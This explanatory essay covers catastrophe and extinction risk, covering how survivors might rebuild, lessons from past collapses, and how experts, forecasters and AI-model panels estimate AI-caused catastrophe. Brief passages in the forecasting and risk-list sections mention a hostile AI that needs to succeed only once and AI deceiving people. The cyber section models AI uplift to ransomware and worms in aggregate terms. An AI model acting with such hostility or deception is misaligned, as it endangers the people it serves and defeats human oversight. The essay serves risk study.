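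A catastrophe could be worse than anything in history and still fall far short of extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference matters enormously, because extinction would also prevent all future generations. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* gives this as a reason to study what would happen to the survivors. Rodriguez considered three cases and judged how likely each was to lead to extinction within about a generation.

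| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Infrastructure and severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, but worse | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. A population of 100 to 1,000 might be enough to avoid serious inbreeding, and small groups have sometimes done well. For example, about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

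The main argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups, and all of them would have to fail. If there are n groups and each has a probability q of dying out, independently of the others, then

chance of extinction = qⁿ

If 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and q, each group's chance of dying out, is a very pessimistic 99%, the chance of extinction is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If they live in 80 groups of 100,000, it is 45%, but it is harder to believe that groups that large would almost certainly die out.

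The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the groups' fates are independent, just as safety arguments are weaker if they may share a mistake. A 5% chance of one disaster that killed every group, such as a new pathogen or a much longer winter than expected, would keep the chance of extinction at 5% or more. Rodriguez acknowledges that shared risks would make the calculation too optimistic, but argues that almost no disaster is equally bad everywhere. The Rutgers results support this for nuclear winter, since some farmland survives even in their worst case, but they don't apply to a disease that travels with the survivors.

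Survivors might not know how to live without shops and running water. In the 1840s the Franklin expedition, with more than 100 well-equipped men, starved in a part of the Arctic where the Inuit had lived for generations. Most city dwellers would be no better prepared. But Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers. If half of them died and only a tenth of the rest could keep farming, at least 50 million would remain. Leftover food and goods might also give a smaller number of survivors between one and ten years to learn. This estimate is for a normal climate, and Rodriguez describes the work as a first step. She spent 5 to 10 hours researching survival without modern systems, using popular books, newspaper articles and interviews.

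### From survival to rebuilding

Survivors might live for thousands of years without rebuilding an industrial society. Rodriguez's estimates don't cover that outcome or a second catastrophe that strikes while people are still weak.

The best evidence that people would at least return to farming is that they invented it several times, in places with little or no contact, including the Middle East, China, Mexico and the Andes. Survivors would also start with domesticated crops, which took the first farmers many generations to breed. However, all of these inventions came after the last ice age, when the climate had become warmer and steadier and humans had already existed for nearly 300,000 years. This suggests that farming is a likely result of a stable climate, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if a catastrophe made the climate unstable for a long time.

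There is less evidence that humanity could redevelop industry, because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. That doesn't show it was a fluke, since it spread from Britain so quickly that no other region had time to industrialize independently.

A script by the video channel A Happier World, which summarises a chapter by the philosopher William MacAskill, considers the death of 99% of humanity. The remaining 80 million people would roughly match the world population in 2500 BC, but they would have libraries, tools and machines to copy, and probably some engineers and chemists. The script concludes that they would probably industrialise again, perhaps over centuries. The main risk it identifies is a shortage of coal, because people have already burned much of the coal near the surface, and survivors might find the rest very hard to reach without the machines that coal once helped to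 build. Metal is less of a problem. Miners have taken the richest ores, but survivors could salvage much of the metal from buildings and vehicles, though they would need fuel to melt it.

Survivors might also be dangerous to one another. Rodriguez worries that groups might avoid contact for fear of disease and so stay too small to last. If a country used only half its nuclear weapons in the first war, as the National Academies suggests, some of the rest could be left for a second. Models of food supply after a war don't include this, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.

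Haydn Belfield argues in his chapter on recovery in Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse* that extinction and permanent collapse are both unlikely, but that we can't rule them out. That seems about right for nuclear war. The world's large, widely spread population supports the case for survival, but the case for rebuilding relies on a single industrial revolution, which had easily accessible coal.

### What past collapses show

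Many past societies have collapsed, but none of those collapses was global. The largest recent survey, Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025), uses a dataset of more than 300 states over 5,000 years, which Kemp calls "Goliaths" because a small group ruled each of them through violence. Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame* reports Kemp's findings that new states nearly always appeared after old ones fell, and that ordinary people were often better off in between. People under the late Roman Empire were about eight centimetres shorter than earlier trends would have predicted, and Mediterranean people grew taller again after it fell. In Somalia, most measures of the quality of life improved in the decade after the government collapsed in 1991.

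Skeletal evidence of health after a collapse comes from people who lived through it or were born later. If a disaster kills a third of the population, the survivors have more land each and may eat better, as happened after the Black Death. Their bones don't show how many people died, so better health afterwards doesn't mean the collapse was good for the average person who faced it.

Stephen Riggins, in his Peace Magazine review *Goliath's Curse* (2026), praises the history but thinks Kemp exaggerates the influence of inequality, and suggests that past collapses may be no guide to the future. A reviewer quoted on Book Marks' *Goliath's Curse* page notes that Kemp admits the early chapters contain a lot of "educated guesswork". The finding that states reappeared is the safer of the two, since it depends only on a record of which states existed.

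The resilience of past societies may not carry over to a global collapse, because their survivors had neighbours. After the atomic bomb, Hiroshima had some trains and water pumps running within days and regained its population within a decade, but it had help from the rest of Japan. Somalia could still buy medicine from abroad after its government collapsed. Even when the Hittite and Mycenaean civilisations fell between 1200 and 1150 BC, the closest example of a wider collapse, Egypt and Assyria survived, though badly weakened. After a global collapse, no working society would be left to send food, sell spare parts or teach lost skills.

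Modern people also have further to fall. Kemp compares our society to a ladder that has lost its lower rungs, and Carrington's *‘Self-termination is most likely’* reports Kemp's view that civilisation will most likely destroy itself. Kemp's publisher, Penguin (2025), goes further and says that a future collapse will "likely be global, swift and irreversible". The record of past states gives good reason to fear a global and swift collapse if today's states depend on one another closely enough, but it gives hardly any evidence that the collapse would be irreversible. Past societies nearly always recovered, so the argument that this one would not has to rest on what has changed, such as used-up coal, nuclear weapons or the lack of neighbours.

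### When people survive but cannot change course

Belfield is less concerned with whether civilisation recovers than with which political and ethical systems would dominate afterwards. They could be much worse than today's. A single regime might come to rule the world, with or without a prior collapse, and keep power permanently. People would survive but could no longer correct the regime's mistakes. Gradually handing decisions to AI systems could have the same result without any human ruler.

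The history of empires suggests that a regime is unlikely to last forever. According to Peace Magazine, Kemp puts the average lifespan of a very large empire at 155 years. If an empire has a constant 1 in 155 chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 1 in 650. Any constant risk, however small, eventually ends a regime. To have a real chance of lasting forever, a regime has to keep reducing the risk. For example, if the risk starts at 1% a year and each year's risk is 1% smaller than the last, the yearly risks add up to 1, and the chance that the regime never falls is about e⁻¹, or 37%.

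In Kemp's data, by contrast, the risk of a state ending rose over its first 200 years and stayed high after that. But every one of those states had rivals, and most had borders that people could cross. A world government would have no foreign enemy to conquer it and no foreign country to shelter its opponents. It could still fall to a rebellion or to a disaster that its rulers handled badly, but surveillance could make rebellion much harder. Kemp calls one version of this future the "Silicon Goliath", in which algorithms destroy democracy and freedom.

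We therefore can't infer from the historical average how long such a regime would last. An analyst who claims it would be permanent should list the ways past regimes ended (conquest, flight, revolt, quarrels among the rulers, natural disaster) and explain what would prevent each one. Long before anyone could call a regime permanent, people can also check whether they can still vote out their rulers, leave the country and organise without permission.

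## Asking experts and forecasters for probabilities

Some probabilities can't be estimated from history, physics or simulation. No record shows how often a leader under pressure would order a nuclear launch, or how likely the survivors of a collapse would be to rebuild industry. Analysts often fill these gaps by asking people for a probability, and lately some have asked AI systems too. The answers can differ by a factor of a thousand or more, depending on whom the analysts ask, how they word the question and how they combine the replies.

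### Four procedures

An analyst can estimate a probability by averaging the answers of several experts, but people tend to defer to senior colleagues, interpret the same question differently and feel surer than they should. Four procedures are meant to reduce these problems.

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe its steps:

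1. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately gives an estimate, with written reasons.
2. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower ones.
3. The experts revise their estimates privately, and the group repeats the process until the answers settle.

Three rounds usually take three to four months. Because the answers are anonymous, nobody has to defend a position in public or give way to a famous colleague. But people drift towards the group average even when the arguments for it are poor, so agreement in the last round doesn't show that the answer is right.

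The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) allows open discussion. Each expert first researches the question alone and gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, in that order. People who start with a best guess tend to set too narrow a range around it. The experts then see one another's anonymous answers and discuss why they differ, which often reveals that they had understood the question differently. Afterwards each expert gives a second answer privately, and the facilitator averages these without requiring the experts to agree.

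Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about 1 true value below the lowest number, 9 in each of the two middle ranges and 1 above the highest.

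weight = calibration × information

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least as far from the expected pattern by chance. The information score measures how narrow an expert's ranges are. Suppose two experts each answer 20 questions. If the true values fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 across the first expert's four intervals, that expert's calibration score is 0.62. If they fall 5, 5, 5 and 5 across the second expert's intervals, the score is 0.00014, because half the true values were outside ranges that should have held 90% of them. The second expert's answers would have to be about 4,500 times as informative to get the same weight, and most analysts would set the weight to zero.

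In 2019 a team led by Jonathan Bamber used Cooke's method to ask 22 specialists how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. The method suits that subject because analysts can write test questions about measured quantities that resemble the unknown ones. Comparable test questions for human extinction are much harder to write.

Reciprocal scoring is designed for questions that may never be answered, or where one outcome would leave no forecasters alive to reward. Each forecaster gives a probability and also predicts the median (middle) answer of other forecasters. The organisers reward accurate predictions of the median, which they can check as soon as the exercise ends. If everyone else is trying to work out the truth, the best way to predict their answers should be to work it out too. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticise most uses of such forecasts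 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, but accept that reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring in tests on subjects such as Covid-19 policy. The method fails if forecasters have an easier way to guess what others will say, such as looking up the last published median.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Over four stages, they made forecasts, worked on them in teams and explained their reasoning, with prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within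 five years and for extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was about six times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction about eight times as likely. The superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons causing a catastrophe this century at 4%, higher than their estimate for AI.

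Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap, even though participants could earn money by persuading one another. Participants who doubted that AI could kill everyone said that it would be hard to reach millions of people in remote places, and they expected humans to defend themselves and keep AI away from critical systems. Others replied that people would give AI control of those systems because it would run them more efficiently, and that a hostile AI might need to succeed only once.

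Different expectations about how soon advanced AI would arrive explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour or change the world as profoundly. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from nine times. The comparison is rough because the second question covered extinction from any cause, not only AI. But it suggests that the two groups mainly disagreed about what would happen once such systems existed.

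In a smaller follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to look for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds. The two sides again remained far apart, with the concerned group putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

It is unclear whether the reciprocal scores show whom to believe. In both groups, people who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts had a median of 3% for a catastrophe by 2100, against 12% for all the AI experts, but that fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, though they were no better at predicting the experts' answers. Hadshar points out that superforecasters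 are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know one another.

The tournament now also provides some direct evidence of forecasters' accuracy, since 38 of its 172 questions had answers by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, but they made different mistakes. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The experts were further off on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50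 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

The experts therefore seem to have expected faster technological change in general, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. The AI results alone don't show that they were also right about extinction. Still, the superforecasters' own answers imply that they should worry more if powerful AI arrives sooner than they thought.

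Two other results limit what anyone can infer from a good record. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Those who did well on the resolved questions were also no more or less worried about the long run than those who did badly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but a median can't remove an error that most of the group shares.

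### Three newer exercises

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophe again in the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the experts' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 is 1% if progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. The median is 5% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

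*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), led from MIT and the University of Queensland, reported much more alarming estimates the same month. The three-round Delphi study began with 272 experts, of whom 214 finished. For each AI risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies take no new precautions. Dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people, came highest at 21.5%, or 12% with pragmatic precautions.

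The third exercise uses forecasts from AI models instead of people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median forecast of four leading models. In September 2026, that median was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050.

| | LEAP experts | MIT Delphi study | AIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
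| Asked in | May–June 2026 | September–November 2025 | September 2026 |
| What counts as a catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion of damage, or comparable social harm | At least 10% of people die |
| How answers are combined | Median | Mean | Median |
| Chance by 2030 | 0.3% | 21.5% for the highest risk | 0.47% |
| Chance by 2050 | 2% | Not asked | 6% |

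The LEAP figures in the table are for AI progress at whatever speed it turns out to have.

Most of the gap between the MIT study and the other two comes from the threshold. Ten percent of humanity is more than 100 times the MIT study's threshold of a million deaths, and Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage. The MIT team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some AI risks already cost more than that every year. The top level in MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* also has no upper limit. It runs from a million deaths to a threat to humanity's existence, and includes authoritarian lock-in and a global breakdown of trust. Readers can't tell how much of the 21.5% is for events near the bottom of that range.

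The same experts can give very different probabilities depending on the threshold for harm. The LEAP panel's experts put the chance of an AI-caused event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62%, but the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by the same date at 2%. On the stricter threshold, the LEAP and AIRO estimates for 2030 are nearly the same, though AIRO's estimate for 2050 is three times as high as LEAP's.

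The combined estimate also depends on the averaging method. If nine experts say 1% and one says 60%, the median is 1% but the mean is almost 7%. The MIT study used means, and Saeri and colleagues report that its experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the catastrophic level. The experts rated only risks in their own field, and some had nominated themselves for the study, so the group may have been unusually worried.

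The 18 risks also overlap, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent. An AI-designed biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and one crisis could set off several of the others. If each risk had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results as a high chance of at least one catastrophe.

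A reader of *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the MIT study, suggested that as AI becomes part of everything, people may associate it with dangers that would exist anyway. The reader wondered whether the probabilities would change much if the question covered all causes, not just AI. The MIT study didn't ask this, but LEAP did. If progress is rapid, its experts give a 15% probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 10% for one caused by AI, so they think AI adds a large risk of its own.

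The MIT team's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is easy to accept for a million deaths but less obvious for $100 billion of damage, about 0.1% of the world's yearly output.

### How wording changes the answer

Small changes in wording can affect answers even more than thresholds do. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the anonymous blogger titotal, describes a survey that the institute gave to 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15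 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

The likely cause is anchoring, the tendency of people's guesses to move towards whatever numbers they have in mind. The lightning example suggests odds in the hundreds of thousands or millions. But percentages can mislead too, because people rarely use one below 1% in daily life. So the experiment shows only that at least one of the two answers is wildly wrong, not that the lower one is right. Experts may be less easily swayed than the public, but it would be rash to assume so without running the same test on them.

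People may also choose a high number to avoid sounding overconfident. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes gives a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, because a lower figure would seem arrogant. Based on geologists' evidence, the chance is about 1 in 14,000. Being unsure about a subject isn't a reason to think a particular rare event is fairly likely.

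Tiny probabilities are hard to combine as well. In one survey that titotal cites, AI experts' estimates of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 billion. Suppose five people answer 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 100 billion. The mean is 2.2%, the median is 0.1%, and the geometric mean, which averages the number of zeros, is about 1 in 40,000. The mean depends almost entirely on the most worried person. The geometric mean would fall a thousandfold if the least worried person added fifteen more zeros to the 100 billion, perhaps without much thought.

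A question can also measure something other than what its authors report. In its first waves, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each at the end of 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but a share of votes is not a probability. Two forecasters with very different beliefs could both have answered 23%:

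| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress is rapid | 10% | 50% |
| Share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it is | 77% | 40% |
| Share that would choose it if it isn't | 17% | 6% |
| Expected share choosing "rapid" | 23% | 23% |

Yarrow Bouchard, a reader, noticed the problem, and titotal raised it with the institute, which corrected *Introducing LEAP* and the report behind it. The question's original wording had the advantage that the organisers can score the forecasts in 2030 by counting the panel's votes. But some respondents probably misread the question too, so nobody can work out their real beliefs from the answers.

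This mistake doesn't change the figures of 1% and 5% for catastrophe by 2050, but it matters to anyone combining the slow and rapid scenarios into one estimate, because that requires knowing how likely each scenario is.

### Are such numbers fit for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not rely on probabilities of extinction from AI. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, but AI has no good reference class. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly can for asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI and society. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons that participants gave in the 2022 tournament and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

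Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is not a good reason to trust a forecaster's judgement about very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about 100 million questions to show reliably which forecaster was better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career with little effect on their score.

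The example is correct, but it depends on the mix of questions, since only one in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. An organiser could catch this fault by asking only about rare events. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 500 unrelated events and the forecasts were right, the chance that none of the events would happen is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. So organisers can test whether someone exaggerates small risks. But they would need about 500,000 questions to do the same for a forecaster who always says 1 in 100,000, and skill at judging ordinary rare events might not extend to extinction.

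The critics also suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. If they had to choose, Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts, because forecasting specialists did better in earlier research. But on the tournament's resolved questions, the two groups were equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters did worse on AI.

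Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument doesn't depend on which way the forecasts are biased. They argue that a government that restricts people must give reasons the public can examine, and that "a group of forecasters said 3%" is not such a reason. The argument is most persuasive for burdensome measures, such as a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They accept forecasts of more ordinary matters, such as AI's effect on jobs.

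One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or, as their essay also claims, that restrictions would increase the danger. By the same logic, policies should also do well if the risk turns out to be high. This seems right, because a government that does nothing about a danger is acting as if the danger were small, even if it never estimates the probability.

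Defenders of rough estimates also argue that even a poor number can contain information. Someone who doesn't know the population of Tanzania still knows it is more than ten thousand and less than a billion, and saying so is more useful than saying nothing. The blogger titotal replies that common sense limits how wrong a guess about Tanzania's population can be, but an estimated probability of extinction can be too high by a factor of a thousand or a billion without looking absurd.

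Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a particular policy would change the risk. That requires a baseline without the policy, which is hard to define for AI because companies already try to make their products controllable. The difference in risk between LEAP's two scenarios doesn't measure what a law to slow AI down would achieve. The risk is five times as high in the rapid scenario, but progress might be slow because of a war or an economic crisis.

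The numbers are more useful for comparing priorities. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts in the tournament disagreed widely about the probability of extinction, but both gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential disasters. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks, the superforecasters gave more to reducing nuclear risk than to AI. People may therefore be able to agree where a little more money should go without settling whether the risk from AI is 0.4% or 3%. The critics' case is strong for very expensive policies, because that difference could determine whether such a policy is justified.

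### AI models as panellists

A panel of AI models costs far less than a human panel and can answer hundreds of questions without tiring. Lorenz and Fritz tested whether such a panel can follow the Delphi procedure. They gave each copy of a model a different professional role, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. In the full procedure, another copy acted as the facilitator and passed on an anonymous summary between rounds.

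The researchers began with quantities they could check. In a single round, the panels estimated how often various AI agents succeed at computer-security tasks, given the results of other agents. The two leading models tested were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the average of the other results. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tests, the estimates became little better than noise, so the models had been using prior information about the agents.

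The panels also came close to human experts on some questions whose answers nobody can check. In one study of how much AI would help people write malware, two human panels differed by 17 points on average, while one of the models differed from the nearer human panel by only 5. But agreement was worse for the distant future, where an independent opinion would have been most valuable. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the 2019 sea-level study, both models' estimates of sea-level rise from the ice sheets by 2050 under strong warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, one model's estimate was 2.6 times the other's.

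Giving the panellists different roles did not make them very independent. In a study of ransomware, estimates from two roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, and by only 0.5 after the panellists saw the summary. Estimates from the same role played by two different models still differed by 4.4 points. Five copies of one model are therefore closer to a single expert asked five times than to five experts, and their agreement is weak evidence of how uncertain the answer is. In the tests with known answers, the panellists' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

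The AI panellists' written reasons make some mistakes easier to find. On one ransomware question, most panellists had multiplied the ransom by the chance that the victim would pay, although the question asked only about the ransom's size. Lorenz and Fritz found the error by reading the reasoning, rewrote the question and ran it again. Correcting the same misunderstanding in a human panel could mean reconvening everyone.

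The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects forecasts from several models, which avoids some of the problems with using copies of one model. Each model searches the web and submits a probability with a short explanation. At launch the four models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Because only two companies made them, the ensemble has fewer than four independent sources of judgement. The models can also find earlier human forecasts online. If they rely on those, agreement between AIRO and a human panel is weaker evidence than it looks.

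The main reason to take AIRO seriously is that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting accuracy. That is good evidence of accuracy on questions that are resolved soon. The same accuracy can't be assumed for 2050, because among the humans in the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had no clear connection with long-run views. Forecasts for 2050 from AIRO's own models range from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The test results don't show which of these is closer to the truth, or whether AIRO's 6% is more accurate than the LEAP experts' 2%.

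AIRO may be more useful for following how estimates change. It runs every week and can forecast the same event under many assumptions. For example, under the assumption of faster progress in AI over the next six months, the models' forecasts of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. But the institute uses the most capable models available, so it will replace the current ones as better ones appear. If AIRO's figure for 2050 rose from 6% to 9% after such a change, the cause might be new evidence about the danger or a new model that tends to give higher probabilities. Running the old models on the new evidence for a few weeks would help tell which.

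## How AI risk research gathers evidence before the event

AI researchers can test the hazard itself, whereas nobody can hold a trial run of a supervolcano or a nuclear war. They can run the same system thousands of times in a closed environment, changing one thing between runs, and see how it behaves before anyone depends on it.

These tests measure what a system can do, or tends to do, in a laboratory. The harm it causes in the world also depends on who uses it, how well other people defend themselves and what damage follows. AI companies' safety frameworks mostly don't estimate that harm. A company names a dangerous capability, such as giving novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, and promises extra safeguards for any system that has it. Nobody can tell whether those safeguards are enough without an estimate of the harm.

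SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an essay by a research group that wants numerical risk estimates for AI, compares AI risk assessment with nuclear safety before 1975. Regulators had argued that the barriers around a reactor would contain any accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a melting core could break through them, so regulators had to show that a meltdown was very unlikely, which required numbers. The first full study appeared in 1975 and was heavily criticised, and the US regulator partly rejected it four years later. But the study had found that much of the risk came from seemingly minor faults, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with such faults. A risk model can therefore identify weak points even if its estimate of the total risk is unreliable. Reactor engineers did have an advantage over AI researchers, because they had designed the parts whose failures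 they were counting.

### From test scores to yearly damage

In December 2025, SaferAI published a method for using test scores to estimate harm from AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes its six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies them to cyberattacks.

1. Choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gives hundreds of possibilities, and the team kept nine. In one, a criminal group attacks small firms with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.
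2. Break each scenario into parameters. Yearly damage is the number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success. The chance of success is itself a chain of steps.
3. Estimate each parameter without AI, mainly from past attacks, and have an expert check it. To test this check, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities that one reviewer received. The reviewer objected to all three.
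4. Choose tests whose scores say something about the parameters. The team used Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. They took five tasks of increasing difficulty from each.
5. Ask experts to connect the two. If a given task is the hardest that an AI system can reliably solve, what would each parameter be? Nine experts did this for the small-firm scenario, which took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the team used simulated experts, which were copies of one AI model playing five different roles.
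6. Simulate. A program picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies them. Many repetitions produce a range of possible yearly losses.

An example with invented numbers shows how the multiplication works.

| Parameter | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
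| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected yearly damage | $20 million | $52.8 million | 2.64 |

No parameter rises by more than 60%, but the damage more than doubles. The team divides the increase among the parameters by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Here the chance of success accounts for ln 1.6 ÷ ln 2.64, or 48%, of the increase.

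In seven of the nine real scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage. It fell in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also found a less interesting cause. For quantities such as damage, the average in the model is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

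If the most likely damage is $200,000 and the range runs from $50,000 to $2 million, the average is $475,000. If the range narrows to between $100,000 and $400,000 and the most likely value stays the same, the average falls to about $217,000. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, so part of the apparent fall in risk came from overconfidence.

On the one scenario that both groups estimated, they gave probabilities close to the human experts' but quantities up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase was in places more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using any of the exact numbers for decisions.

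The estimates of where attackers fail most often may be more useful than the total, because a firm can act on them even if it doesn't believe the total. In the small-firm scenario, attackers without AI failed more often at gaining extra permissions on a computer than at moving on to other computers. With late-2025 AI, they failed more often at moving on to other computers.

A reader of SaferAI's essay asked why the team didn't simply describe an AI system to experts and ask them to estimate the yearly damage. The reader argued that fixed parameters leave out effects that could outweigh everything else, such as criminals attacking more often when attacks are profitable and firms spending more on defence when they are losing money. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that each expert might imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. This reply justifies the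 narrow questions better than it justifies the model. If experts agree on every parameter and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about the model's structure, which they were never asked about. The team hopes to collect both kinds of estimate and compare them. The same kind of check exposed inconsistent answers about Carlsmith's chain.

### From cyberattacks to catastrophes

Cyberattacks are common, so forecasts of AI-enabled attacks can start from a baseline. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* reports a 2025 survey of security experts and forecasters about programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. They estimated what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers perform at an elite level. In that scenario, the median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly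 damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

That is still very far from the death of a tenth of humanity. SaferAI's method is weakest for catastrophes that large because it relies on experts' estimates of their uncertainty around an average, so it largely misses rare, enormous losses. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling those losses separately.

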